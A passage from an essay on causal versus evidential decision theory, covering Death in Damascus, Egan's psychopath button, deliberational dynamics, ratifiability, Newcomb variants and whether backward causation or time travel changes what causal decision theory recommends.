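Going to Aleppo saves the man exactly if Death is waiting in Damascus, so its causal utility is his credence that Death is there. If the predictions are perfect, Death is in Damascus exactly if the man will be too. As Gallow derives, it follows that

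U(Aleppo) = credence that he will stay in Damascus

U(Damascus) = credence that he will go to Aleppo

If the man is 80 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo, going there has a utility of 0.2 and staying has a utility of 0.8, so CDT recommends staying. If he then becomes 80 per cent sure that he will stay, the utilities swap and CDT recommends Aleppo. If the Predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the utilities in the first case are 0.206 and 0.794, and the recommendation still reverses when his credence passes one half.

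EDT avoids this difficulty. With 99 per cent accuracy, each city has a news value of 0.01, whatever the man expects to do. According to the Alignment Forum's *Death in Damascus*, an evidentialist thinks he is equally doomed in either city and picks the one where his last day will be more comfortable.

Gallow's Cake in Damascus reverses the payoffs. A fairy godmother has left cake, which the agent wants, in whichever city she predicted the agent would choose. The utility of each city then equals the agent's credence in going there, so CDT endorses whatever the agent already expects to do. If the agent is 60 per cent sure of going to Aleppo, for example, CDT recommends Aleppo.

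### The psychopath button

In Death in Damascus both options look equally bad, so it is hard to say that CDT recommends the wrong one. The philosopher Andy Egan published a less symmetrical case in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be better without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Paul's character, which his choice reveals but doesn't change, takes the place of a Predictor's forecast.

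Let not pressing be worth 0, pressing as a non-psychopath 10, and pressing as a psychopath −100. If p is Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, then

U(pressing) = 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is positive when p is below 1/11 (about 0.09) and negative when p is above. Suppose Paul thinks 90 per cent of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 2 per cent of people who wouldn't. If he starts out 99 per cent sure he won't press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.029. Pressing then has a causal utility of about 6.8, and CDT seems to recommend it. The news value of pressing is 10 − 110 × 0.9 = −89, so EDT recommends not pressing.

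Egan considered the case a counterexample to CDT, and most people share his judgement that pressing would be irrational. Schwarz replies that CDT recommends pressing only in a superficial sense. He thinks a rational agent in Paul's position should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

### Deliberation that changes its own inputs

Brian Skyrms's deliberational dynamics describe how an agent could reach that undecided state. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, sets out the procedure roughly as follows:

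1. Give each available act a credence strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate each act's causal utility from the current credences.
3. Raise the credence in the act with the higher utility, without becoming certain of it.
4. Update the credences about everything the act is evidence for, and return to step 2.

The agent stops when another round would change nothing. There are many possible rules for how far to shift in step 3. A simple one is to move the credence by a quarter of the difference between the two utilities. For a man who starts out 80 per cent sure of going to Aleppo, and who faces a perfect Predictor, this gives

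| Round | Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.5375 | 0.4625 | 0.5375 |

The distance from one half shrinks by half in every round, so the man approaches a state in which he considers both cities equally likely and equally good. With cake, the same rule drives the credence away from one half. An agent who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.725 and 0.8375, and then becomes certain that he will go to Aleppo. An agent at exactly one half stays there, but one who starts even slightly above or below it ends up certain of one city.

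Paul's deliberation settles where pressing and not pressing are equally good, which requires p to be 1/11. On the figures above, this happens when his credence in pressing is about 0.08. If that credence is 0.05, pressing has a utility of about 3, so he becomes more inclined to press. If it is 0.15, pressing has a utility of about −6.7, so he becomes less inclined to press. In Newcomb's problem, the procedure ends with two-boxing. Fusco uses the same dynamics to defend CDT in cases where the laws of nature act as the predictor.

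Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do on reaching such a state. William Harper argued in 1986 that the only permissible choice in Death in Damascus is a mixed act that gives each city a chance of one half. In the words Lu quotes, the agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Joyce argued in 2012 that the agent may pick either act, because both are now equally good given everything the agent knows. He compares acting on the first calculation to playing blackjack without looking at one's face-down card. Paul's initial leaning towards pressing is readily available evidence about his character, and he should use it before he acts.

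This answers the charge that CDT requires Paul to press, but not the charge that it allows him to. If he may pick either act, he may press, and anyone who sees him do so should be 90 per cent confident that he has just killed himself. Joyce accepts this and gives little weight to the intuition that Paul may not press, since psychologists have found many errors of judgement that survive reflection. Arntzenius also thinks deliberation can end in a spread of credences. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act's rationality and Joyce doesn't. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should end with a choice.

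Philosophers also dispute whether the button adds anything to the case against CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* similarly defends CDT by appealing to what causalists already say about Newcomb's problem. The comparison is partly fair, because in both cases the objection relies on what the act would reveal. But causalists should worry that someone who has just pressed the button thinks, for causal reasons, that not pressing would have been far better, whereas someone who has just taken both boxes still thinks that two-boxing was the better act.

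### Permissions that lapse

Gallow defends CDT but regards this dependence on the agent's own expectations as a defect, because an agent shouldn't lose permission to do something merely by doing it. Suppose the man in Damascus is 60 per cent sure that he will stay. CDT permits him to go to Aleppo, but as he prepares to leave, he becomes confident that he will go, and CDT no longer permits it. In the version with cake, CDT forbids someone who expects to go to Aleppo from going to Damascus, but the prohibition lapses once they set out for Damascus.

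Yet Gallow thinks CDT is right about the instrumental value of each act, meaning how far it would bring about what the agent wants. If the man is riding to Aleppo, he should believe that the ride is killing him and that staying would save his life. Gallow argues that the man can control whether he dies, even though he can't control his credence that he will. He calls it a fatalistic illusion to think that it doesn't matter where the man goes because he can be sure of dying either way. A friend who knew that Death was in Aleppo would see great value in staying, even if certain that the man wouldn't stay. Gallow finds the same instability, and gives the same defence, in some choices where an oracle has revealed part of the outcome.

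The defence is persuasive about the value of the man's options but doesn't help him choose. He can agree that, whichever city he is heading for, the other is better, and still have no stable way to act on that judgement. Gallow doesn't claim otherwise, and has proposed changes to CDT elsewhere.

One proposal is to require a ratifiable act, which now means an act that has the highest causal utility given that the agent performs it. Going to either city isn't ratifiable, but tossing a coin is if Death can't foresee how it lands. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable. Given that he presses, pressing is worth −89 and not pressing is worth 0. Given that he doesn't press, pressing would have been worth 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8, which is more than the 0 he gets by not pressing.

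A ratifiable act may still be a bad choice. In a case Egan credits to Anil Gupta, cigar smokers would tend to be better off smoking cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would tend to be better off smoking cigars. Both groups would be worst off not smoking, while nonsmokers are best off as they are. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, but someone torn between cigars and cigarettes has excellent evidence that it would be the worst one for them.

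Gallow and David Barnett have separately suggested comparing degrees of ratifiability. An act's degree is its causal utility minus that of the alternative, both calculated on the assumption that the agent performs the act. Pressing scores −89 and not pressing −7.8, so by this rule Paul shouldn't press. Two-boxing scores +$1,000 and one-boxing −$1,000, so the rule also gives the causalist answer to Newcomb's problem. It ranks the two cities equally.

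Many causalists want these verdicts, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gallow later argued that any theory which removes instability must give up the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning. Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argue that solutions to instability are hard to reconcile with two-boxing. If they are right, a causalist who revises the theory to handle the button may weaken the case for taking both boxes.

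### Dicing with Death

In 2014 Ahmed added a merchant to Gibbard and Harper's story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin, and the man will go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether the man will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. Let survival be worth 10 and let the fee be f.

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|--|--|--|
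| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | 5 − f on average | 5 − f on average |

If e is the man's credence that Death is in Damascus, going to Aleppo has a causal utility of 10e and staying has one of 10 × (1 − e). These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Buying the toss for a fee of f is worth only 5 − f, so CDT never recommends buying it, however small the fee.

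If the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, each city has a news value of 0.1, and an evidentialist will pay up to 4.9 for the toss. People who buy the toss survive half the time, compared with 1 per cent of the time for those who choose for themselves. Ahmed considers it absurd to refuse the toss.

Joyce replies that a man who has finished deliberating already gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, so he would be paying for something he already has. Joyce is right about the man's unconditional credences. But the man also knows that once he picks a city, he should be almost certain that Death is there, and that buying the toss would not have this effect. Evidentialists and causalists disagree about whether that knowledge should affect his choice, just as they do in Newcomb's problem.

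Lu tries to undermine the example instead. If the man can randomise in his head, or toss a coin of his own, he has no reason to buy a toss. If he can't, he ends his deliberation indifferent between the cities and picks one for no reason, and it is unclear how Death could foresee the pick. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but a man who has never met Death has no record of choosing in such circumstances. Death might instead simulate the man's reasoning, but the simulation would also end in indifference.

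Lu then compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot and leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, using the gadget at the moment of the kick stops him from reading the direction, and CDT recommends it. If he decides when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget doesn't help and still leaves a scar. Lu's diagnosis is that people want to buy the toss because they imagine Death as the goalkeeper who keeps watching, when Death has already made his prediction, like the goalkeeper who closes his eyes.

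The diagnosis may explain some people's intuitions, but a committed evidentialist would use the gadget in both cases, since it raises the expected rate of scoring from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Lu concedes that causalists will fare badly against Death if the story is coherent, and the argument doesn't show that the story is incoherent. A pick made for no reason still has causes, and a detailed enough simulation might include them. Death's accuracy doesn't need to be extraordinary either. At 70 per cent, each city has a news value of 3, and an evidentialist would still pay up to 2 for the toss. Lu's challenge does establish that Death must be able to predict more than the reasoning that leads to indifference.

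### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem combines an unstable choice with a later bet. In the first stage the opaque box contains $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. Before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting "right" wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. Betting "wrong" wins $75 if the forecast was wrong and loses $25 if it was right. The total payoffs, as Neal tabulates them, are:

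| Plan | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|--|--|--|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast, two-boxing and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting "right". One-boxing and betting "wrong" also pays $50 more than two-boxing and betting "right". A causalist who chooses a complete plan in advance will therefore never plan to bet "right".

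Suppose the Predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. Once the agent has chosen a box or boxes, betting "right" has an expected value of 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and betting "wrong" has an expected value of −$5. A causalist therefore bets "right" at the second stage, which completes a plan that is $50 worse than another whatever the forecast was. Two-boxers like to tell one-boxers that they could have done better, and Ahmed points out that causalists face the same complaint here. Evidentialists face it too, because they one-box and bet "right" for a news value of $85, so the complaint doesn't favour either theory.

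Causalists can answer that the agent never chooses a whole plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ahmed's objections rely on a controversial principle about sequences of choices. An agent controls each choice only when the time comes to make it, and on a common view, a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational.

Neal answers that the problem can't arise without fantastic technology. If someone has decided to bet "wrong" and is choosing how many boxes to take, one-boxing guarantees $75. Two-boxing has a causal utility of 200c − 25 dollars, where c is their credence that the forecast was one-boxing, so it is better when c is above one half. Leaning towards two-boxing lowers c, and leaning towards one-boxing raises it, just as in Death in Damascus.

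To see how such a person would ever decide, Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2", with a button that switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and whichever number is showing when the hidden timer runs out becomes the choice. The person presses the button each time the other option starts to look better. The final number depends on the exact timing of the presses, which may depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. A Predictor with only statistics about groups of people could not predict that number.

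The agent also shouldn't expect the forecast to be right. At the balance point c is one half, and if the choice is effectively random, the forecast is right with probability one half. Betting "wrong" then has an expected value of $25, so the agent has no reason to abandon the plan. The two stages conflict only if the forecast is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

This doesn't cover every causalist. Ahmed also describes a "sophisticated" agent who foresees betting "right" and compares only the two plans that end that way. One-boxing is then worth 200c − 75 dollars and two-boxing $25, so one-boxing is better when c is above one half. As in the case with cake, leaning towards an act makes it look better, and the agent settles on whatever the initial credence favours, which a Predictor might well foresee. Neal doubts that first impressions should decide the matter but doesn't pursue the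 point, so for a sophisticated causalist we have to rely on the reply about sequences.

If the Predictor simulates participants' thoughts almost perfectly, Neal again treats the agent as equally likely to be the real participant or the simulated one. The agent's average payoff then depends on the plan that the other follows. Two-boxing and betting "right" is always worse than one-boxing and betting "wrong", which leaves three plans:

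| Agent's plan | Other: one box, bet "right" | Other: one box, bet "wrong" | Other: two boxes, bet "wrong" |
|--|--|--|--|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | $100 | $50 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $100 | $75 | $125 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $50 | $125 | −$25 |

The agent should expect the other to adopt the same plan. One-boxing and betting "right" is the only plan that is still best given that expectation, so it is the only ratifiable one. It pays $125, and the agent will have no reason to change the bet at the second stage. CDT and EDT then give the same recommendation.

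Neal also considers putting some money in the transparent box. With $40 there, deliberation could instead settle on a mixture of the two plans that bet "wrong", worth $99.50 on average. He follows Arntzenius in choosing the better of the two stable states, which is reasonable but goes beyond the instruction to maximise causal utility. He questions whether it is reasonable to imagine a simulation this accurate, since unstable deliberation could magnify the smallest error.

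## When the choice causes the earlier event

In most of the cases so far, the agent's choice doesn't affect what the Predictor did beforehand. Now suppose the Predictor sees the choice instead of forecasting it, using a device that sends a message from the moment of choosing back to when the Predictor prepares the boxes. The choice then causes the million to be there or not. This is backward causation, which Nozick ruled out, and it changes what CDT recommends.

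Dependency hypotheses show why. With backward causation in play, the agent has three to consider:

| Dependency hypothesis | One-boxing yields | Two-boxing yields |
|--|--|--|
| The box is full whatever the agent does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The box is empty whatever the agent does | $0 | $1,000 |
| The box is full if the agent one-boxes and empty if the agent two-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

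Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem does not include the bottom row, which has the same form as the student's hypothesis that she would pass only if she studied. For an agent who is certain of the hypothesis in that row, one-boxing has a causal utility of $1,000,000 and two-boxing has one of $1,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing. The dominance argument fails here for the same reason as the student's.

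Lewis's formula doesn't mention time. Bourne and Caddick Bourne report that Lewis thought Newcomb's story could be told equally well with a Predictor who guesses after the agent has chosen. Putting the prediction first is just an efficient way to persuade readers that the choice doesn't affect it. Joyce would say that an agent who believes the choice causes the earlier prediction no longer faces a Newcomb problem. EDT and CDT then both recommend one-boxing, although only the causalist needs to know about the causal link to reach that conclusion.

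### A small credence in backward causation

An agent may be unsure how the Predictor does it. Let q be the agent's credence that the link is backward causation, and suppose that the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whether the link is backward causation or something ordinary, such as a common cause. If it is backward causation, one-boxing gives the box a 0.99 chance of being full and two-boxing gives it a 0.01 chance. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, a difference of $979,000. If the link is ordinary, two-boxing is better by $1,000. Hence

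U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $980,000 − $1,000

A causal decision theorist should take one box if they think the probability q that the choice causes the earlier event is greater than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.00102. At q = 0.01, the expected value of one-boxing is $8,800 higher. The threshold for a Predictor with accuracy R is 0.001/(2R − 1), which rises as the Predictor becomes less accurate but is still only 0.005 when R is 0.6.

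Nozick's story excludes backward causation, so q is zero by stipulation, and a causalist can dismiss even so small a credence when working out what CDT recommends in the story. But someone who actually met the Predictor would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the link was ordinary, and a stipulation could not give them that confidence.

Another response is that equally strange hypotheses, such as that two-boxing causes the million to appear, might cancel out the original one. But such a hypothesis would have to be about as credible as the original, and the Predictor's record counts heavily against this one, because two-boxers nearly always find the box empty.

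How high q should be depends on how easily the agent can explain the record in other ways. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of one in a million that they will meet a Predictor who sees the future, and one in ten thousand that they will meet one who reaches 99 per cent accuracy by ordinary means. If they become convinced that they have met a Predictor with that accuracy, the ordinary explanation is still a hundred times more probable, but q is about 0.0099, nearly ten times the threshold. Neal's statistical Predictor, with an accuracy of 0.77 and a method anyone can understand, gives the agent no such reason to take backward causation seriously.

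The agent could also look for direct evidence by checking the Predictor's record with people who let a coin decide after the boxes were ready. A Predictor who sees future choices would still be right about these people, whereas one who relies on statistics about people would be right about half of them. Nozick's rule that the Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random happens to prevent this test.

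### Dummett and the dancing chief

A causalist who could prove that backward causation is impossible could set q to zero. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, argues that the common argument for this, that nobody can change what has already happened, is confused. He imagines a parent who hears that a ship went down two hours ago with few survivors, and who prays that their son was among the survivors. The parent is asking God, who knew at the time that the prayer would come, to have saved the son then, rather than to undo a drowning now.

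An objector may say that the prayer is pointless, because it can't help if the son has drowned and isn't needed if he hasn't. Dummett points out that fatalists in London used the same argument during the wartime bombing, saying that a bomb would either kill you or not, so there was no point in going to the shelter. He allows the fatalist a sense of "if" in which someone who is going to survive will survive even if they take no precautions. But in that sense it can also be true that they will die if they take no precautions, provided that they do take them. The precautions may therefore be what saves them.

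The argument for two-boxing also starts from the premise that the money is either there or not. If Dummett is right, the two-boxer needs a further premise, that the choice makes no difference to the contents, as the proviso on dominance requires.

Dummett's main example is a chief whose young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and travel home for two days. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over by the last two. He has evidence that those two days matter. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results. The present chief twice fell ill after four days, and both times the hunters turned out to have behaved badly. Two illnesses are a small sample, but they are better evidence than a correlation alone. If a common cause made the hunters brave and the chief energetic, an unrelated illness would stop the dance without affecting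 the hunters.

In 1954 Dummett defended a similar habit. Someone finds that whenever they say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and can discover no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a Newcomb problem by making each "Click!" cost tuppence. If the word is only a sign of what is inside, CDT recommends silence, because keeping quiet saves tuppence whether or not the envelope contains a bill. If the word prevents the bill, CDT recommends saying it, provided that bills had been costing more than tuppence per envelope on average.

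Dummett changed how he described such links. In 1954 he called them "quasi-causal", because he thought causes start processes that run forwards in time, but by 1964 he was writing about backward causation. Price and Liu argue that causalists can't say what CDT recommends here until they have settled what counts as a cause, and that they should settle this by asking what it is rational to do.

Dummett favoured one-boxing when he discussed Newcomb's problem directly in 1986. He accepted that a one-boxer might afterwards be entitled to say "If I had taken both boxes, I would have got more", but thought this was only a fact about how we use such sentences. Price and Liu think this reply is too quick, because a causalist can answer that our ordinary standards of rationality depend on those same sentences.

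### Trying to catch the cause out

In the bilking argument against backward causation, an experimenter finds out whether the earlier event has happened. If it has, the experimenter prevents its supposed cause, and if it hasn't, the experimenter produces the supposed cause. If the experiment succeeds regularly, the later event doesn't cause the earlier one. Newcomb used similar reasoning. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, he discussed an "antitelephone" for sending messages into the past and concluded that it was impossible because it would allow a contradiction.

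Dummett applies the test to the chief by challenging him to dance after observers have reported that the hunters were cowards. There are three possible results:

- The chief dances, which weakens the correlation.
- Something unconnected with the hunt, such as a snake bite, stops him.
- He dances and later learns that the observers were lying.

If he rarely manages to dance after real cowardice, and accidents don't stop him suspiciously often, the test doesn't refute him. But he then has to treat his own dancing as evidence that the observers were wrong, so he can no longer claim to know from their report what happened, regardless of whether he dances. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, disagrees, arguing that the idea of intentionally bringing about past events makes sense without restricting what the agent knows.

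The box case helps clarify this disagreement. If the Predictor sees the future perfectly and the million box is transparent, the agent can choose a plan that depends on what they see in the box.

| Agent's plan | Contents consistent with the plan |
|--|--|
| One-box whatever is there | Full |
| Two-box whatever is there | Empty |
| One-box if the box is full, two-box if it is empty | Full or empty |
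| Two-box if the box is full, one-box if it is empty | None |

The plan in the last row is the bilking experiment. An agent who carries it out two-boxes when the box is full, though two-boxing should have left it empty, and one-boxes when the box is empty, though one-boxing should have filled it. Either the Predictor makes a mistake or something stops the agent. With an opaque box, the agent has to choose without knowing the contents, so only the plans in the top two rows are available, and each is consistent with some contents. An opaque box therefore prevents the experiment, as long as nobody who knows the contents can reveal them to the agent.

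Garrett's view looks plausible for an agent who sees that the box is full and one-boxes, because this agent knows about the earlier event and can still believe that one-boxing caused it. Knowing about the event is a problem only for an agent who uses that knowledge to act against the causal link, for example by taking both boxes.

### Schmidt's dwarfs

*Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt, 1998) describes a physical model with a barrier of this kind. In a deterministic world that obeys classical physics, there are dwarfs made of particles vastly smaller than ours. They can measure a person's particles accurately enough to predict the person's behaviour for the next 24 hours. The player finds a £1,000 cheque on the kitchen table next to a box that looks empty. The box holds a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect. This cheque is for £1,000,000 if the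 dwarfs have predicted that the player will leave the £1,000, and for nothing otherwise. The player has one minute to decide.

The dwarfs write the small cheque almost 24 hours before that minute begins. They can affect human-sized things only by nudging particles, and a nudge takes more than 24 hours to produce a visible result, so they can't tell the player in time what they wrote. Schmidt uses these limits to rule out causal loops. Any influence of the choice on the dwarfs would reach back at most 24 hours, and the dwarfs need at least 24 hours and one minute to influence the player. Any influence that went from the choice to the dwarfs and back to the player would therefore arrive at least a minute after the choice.

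Schmidt admits that there are reasons not to call this backward causation. No matter or energy travels from the choice back to the cheque, and an earlier arrangement of particles causes both. He gives the common cause little weight, because in a deterministic world an earlier state of the universe causes everything, and the same argument could be used to deny that any later event causes another. In favour of backward causation, he says that the player leaves the £1,000 as a means of getting the million, and that people would hold players responsible for the predicted result. In one variant, robots kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000, and Schmidt thinks a court would give a life sentence to a player who took the money. He concludes that the choice causes the prediction in an "anthropic" sense, suited to human purposes, but not in a mechanical sense.

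This isn't backward causation in the ordinary sense. When someone pushes a glass off a table, an earlier state of the universe also causes both the push and the fall, but it causes the fall through the push. If something had stopped the hand, the glass would have stayed on the table. But if something from outside the system stopped the player's hand at the last second, the small cheque would stay as it was and the dwarfs would have been wrong. Schmidt's claim about means and ends assumes that leaving the £1,000 is a way of getting the million, which two-boxers deny. A causalist on the jury would also point out that the robots had already killed the dwarf or spared it.

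A player who understands the dwarfs' method should therefore have a q of practically zero, and CDT recommends taking the £1,000. The dwarfs' advice is close to this. They advise anyone who asks before the prediction to leave the £1,000, and say that advice given afterwards is futile. The model does offer an answer to Mackie's claim that nothing like Newcomb's story could happen, although Schmidt had not finished proving that the physics works.

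Schmidt's player may still think "If I had taken the £1,000, the small cheque would have been for nothing." The forum post *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* explains how this can be true without backward causation. In a deterministic world, a consistent story in which the player chooses differently must also have a different past. Within the story, causes still come before their effects.

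The philosopher Pruss (2010) argues that if the prediction would have been different had the agent chosen differently, the choice helps to explain the prediction. He thinks a causal theorist should treat this kind of dependence like causal dependence and take one box. But he assumes that the choice is not deterministic and doesn't know what to say about deterministic choices, so his argument doesn't apply to Schmidt's player.

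### Changing the past and affecting it

Time travel would involve backward causation in the ordinary sense, because a traveller's arrival is an effect of a later departure. Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, looks back at Lewis's 1976 paper of the same name, which defended the possibility of time travel. Lewis's traveller, Tim, hates his grandfather. He goes back to 1920, buys an excellent rifle, and one day in 1921 lies in wait beside Grandfather's route to work. Tim will fail, because Grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis expects him to fail for some commonplace reason, such as a sudden noise or a loss of nerve, and not because a special force protects Grandfather.

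Tim can affect 1921. He rents a room that year, for example, and the landlord has the rent because Tim came. But Tim can't change 1921 from a year that Grandfather survived into one that he didn't, because there is only one 1921. The same distinction applies to a Predictor who sees the future. One-boxing would cause the box to have been full all along, rather than turn an empty box into a full one.

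Tim can kill Grandfather in the sense that he has the skill, the weapon and a clear shot, but he can't in the sense that killing Grandfather is incompatible with what happened later. Lewis thought that there was no contradiction as long as we don't switch senses halfway through. Kadri Vihvelin objects that we normally call something an option only if we would, or at least might, succeed if we tried, and by that standard Tim can't kill Grandfather. Wasserman agrees with her. In the transparent-box case, an agent who sees the million and knows that the Predictor's view of the future is perfect has two free hands but is bound to fail if they try to take both boxes. If Vihvelin is right, two-boxing isn't an option for this agent, so CDT and EDT can't recommend different choices.

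Lewis also accepted causal loops as possible, such as a traveller who learns how to build a time machine from his older self. Each step in the loop has an explanation, but the loop as a whole has none. Lewis found this strange but no worse than a Big Bang without a cause. An agent is in the same kind of loop if they one-box because the box is full and the box is full because they one-box.

Lewis's account of causation fits these cases less well than he thought. To judge what would have happened without some event, he considers imaginary worlds that match ours for as long as possible without any large violation of the laws of nature. Wasserman shows that the result depends on the traveller's size. If a person hadn't set off for 1955, they wouldn't have arrived there, because a whole person appearing from nowhere would be an enormous miracle. But if someone hadn't sent a single electron to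 1955, the electron would have arrived anyway, because its appearance would be a tiny miracle that preserves 30 more years of matching history. On Lewis's account, then, a causalist should two-box if the Predictor learns of the choice from one electron and one-box if the Predictor learns of it from a newspaper. That difference is absurd, so a causalist who takes backward causation seriously needs another account of it.

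### How unlikely is time travel?

If travellers like Tim kept trying, something would have to go wrong every time. Paul Horwich argued in 1987 that such a string of coincidences is extremely unlikely, and that time travel therefore is too. In *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel* (2026), Price withdraws his earlier support for this argument. Nicholas Smith and Jenann Ismael persuaded him that it begs the question, because the coincidences are unlikely only if there is no time travel.

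Ismael's example is a rocket that sends a probe into the past unless it has already detected the probe's arrival. She imagines 70 of these rockets, each making one attempt a minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years. That is about 417 million attempts, and each one fails because of some malfunction or accident. In a world that allows such rockets, we should expect this run of failures, even though it looks incredible to us.

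Price still considers time travel highly implausible. One could defend Aristotle's physics against Galileo by supposing that some accident always spoils the decisive experiment, and nobody could disprove this. Scientists reject this defence because it is clumsy and they have a better theory. Price thinks theories with causal loops are similarly unattractive at present.

That is a good reason for a low credence, but it doesn't establish whether the credence should be below one in 980 for someone facing a Predictor with an astonishing record. It also applies specifically to loops. Price takes seriously the idea that measurements influence the earlier states of quantum particles, provided that nobody can learn about the effect in time to interfere. An opaque box likewise keeps the chooser from learning about the effect in time. A quantum effect of this kind is very different from a Predictor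 who sees choices, but the causalist can't dismiss the Predictor just by pointing out how badly time travellers' plans would have to go wrong.

### Effingham's time travellers

Nikk Effingham thinks time travel should lead causalists to choose as evidentialists do, even where no physical process connects the choice to the outcome. In *Time travel* (2020), he holds that time travellers are able to do impossible things but never will. Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote several of his cases.

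In one, Effingham's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and warns that a nuclear war will kill everyone. His friends could produce the same warning without a war by tricking the present Effingham into believing that the war has happened, poisoning him with polonium and sending him back. In another case, from Daniel Nolan, you travel to an archaeological dig where people keep what they find. Tomorrow's newspaper, which is probably accurate, says that someone with one thumb will find the statue you want. Everyone else appears to have both thumbs, and you have hedge clippers. Effingham thinks that the friends should use the poison and you should use the clippers, and that both choices should count as rational under CDT.

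Effingham imagines a healthy, determined man who plans to travel to 1930 and kill his grandfather. A bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one that he will succeed. Nobody should bet on him, yet if we consider only his health, skill and determination, it seems true that he would succeed if he tried. Effingham concludes that the conditional relevant to rational choice is that the man would fail if he tried, even if failure would take a freak accident. On his view, when we ask what would happen if someone did something, we should count any possible course of events, however freakish, as closer to reality than an impossible one. In its announcement of the book, the University of Birmingham explains that because the killing must fail, everything that could stop it becomes more likely.

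The plague case applies this rule to an agent's own choice. You can trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine, which would reduce your utility by 20 units. You are practically certain that the journey won't succeed, because Effingham has argued that nearly all such journeys are impossible. The only thing that could stop the enemy is a fatal virus, which would result from a very improbable chance event next week. The enemy's death is worth 1,000, survival 0 and a successful journey −10,000.

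If you hold the tiny chance of the virus fixed, the trick has a causal utility of about −10,020. By Effingham's rule, though, the virus would strike if you played the trick and wouldn't if you didn't, so the trick is worth 1,000 − 20 = 980, which is also its news value. Effingham grants that the trick doesn't push the virus into existence as one snooker ball pushes another. He thinks the virus's dependence on the trick is either causation or a good enough substitute for it in these strange cases.

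The bet supports the rule less than it seems to. Someone deciding whether to bet has no influence on the killing and gives it a credence of zero, so the ordinary formula for U already gives betting a lower value than not betting. The rule makes a difference only where the agent's own choice determines whether anyone attempts the impossible, as in the plague case.

### Keeping both thumbs

Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that the argument is at best about impossibility, and that time travel alone adds nothing. Finding the statue depends on cutting off your thumb only if you would find it after cutting the thumb off and wouldn't find it otherwise. If we hold the newspaper report fixed, you can't find the statue while you have both thumbs. But losing a thumb doesn't make anyone better at digging, and another person with one thumb could find the statue instead.

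We could also hold fixed that everyone else has two thumbs. Then you would find the statue if you cut off your thumb, but only because the fixed facts already imply that you find it and have one thumb. It is as if the newspaper had named you as the finder. If you read that, you could reasonably be pleased about the statue, regret that you will lose your thumb, and still choose not to cut it off.

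Bourne and Caddick Bourne think the same reply works for the war, but the cases differ. Finding a statue takes luck, which a missing thumb doesn't provide, whereas peace requires only that nobody start a war. If the deception would fully explain the warning, it could well be true that there would be peace if the friends carried it out. To show that there would otherwise be war, Effingham has to hold the warning fixed, even though it is an effect of what the friends do. Whether causalists may use such exotic evidence in this way is disputed.

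Bourne and Caddick Bourne also defend two-boxing when the Predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent takes. Someone who decides to take both can get the million only if an accident leaves them with just one. They think a causalist may still decide to take both, reasoning that if the million is there, at least they won't have given up the extra thousand on purpose. They allow that a causalist may also decide to take one, and see this as another case where each side can make the other look absurd.

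CDT isn't so permissive here. Let f be the chance that an accident turns a decision to two-box into taking one box, and suppose that nothing interferes with a decision to one-box. With the usual payoffs,

U(deciding to two-box) = f × $1,000,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000

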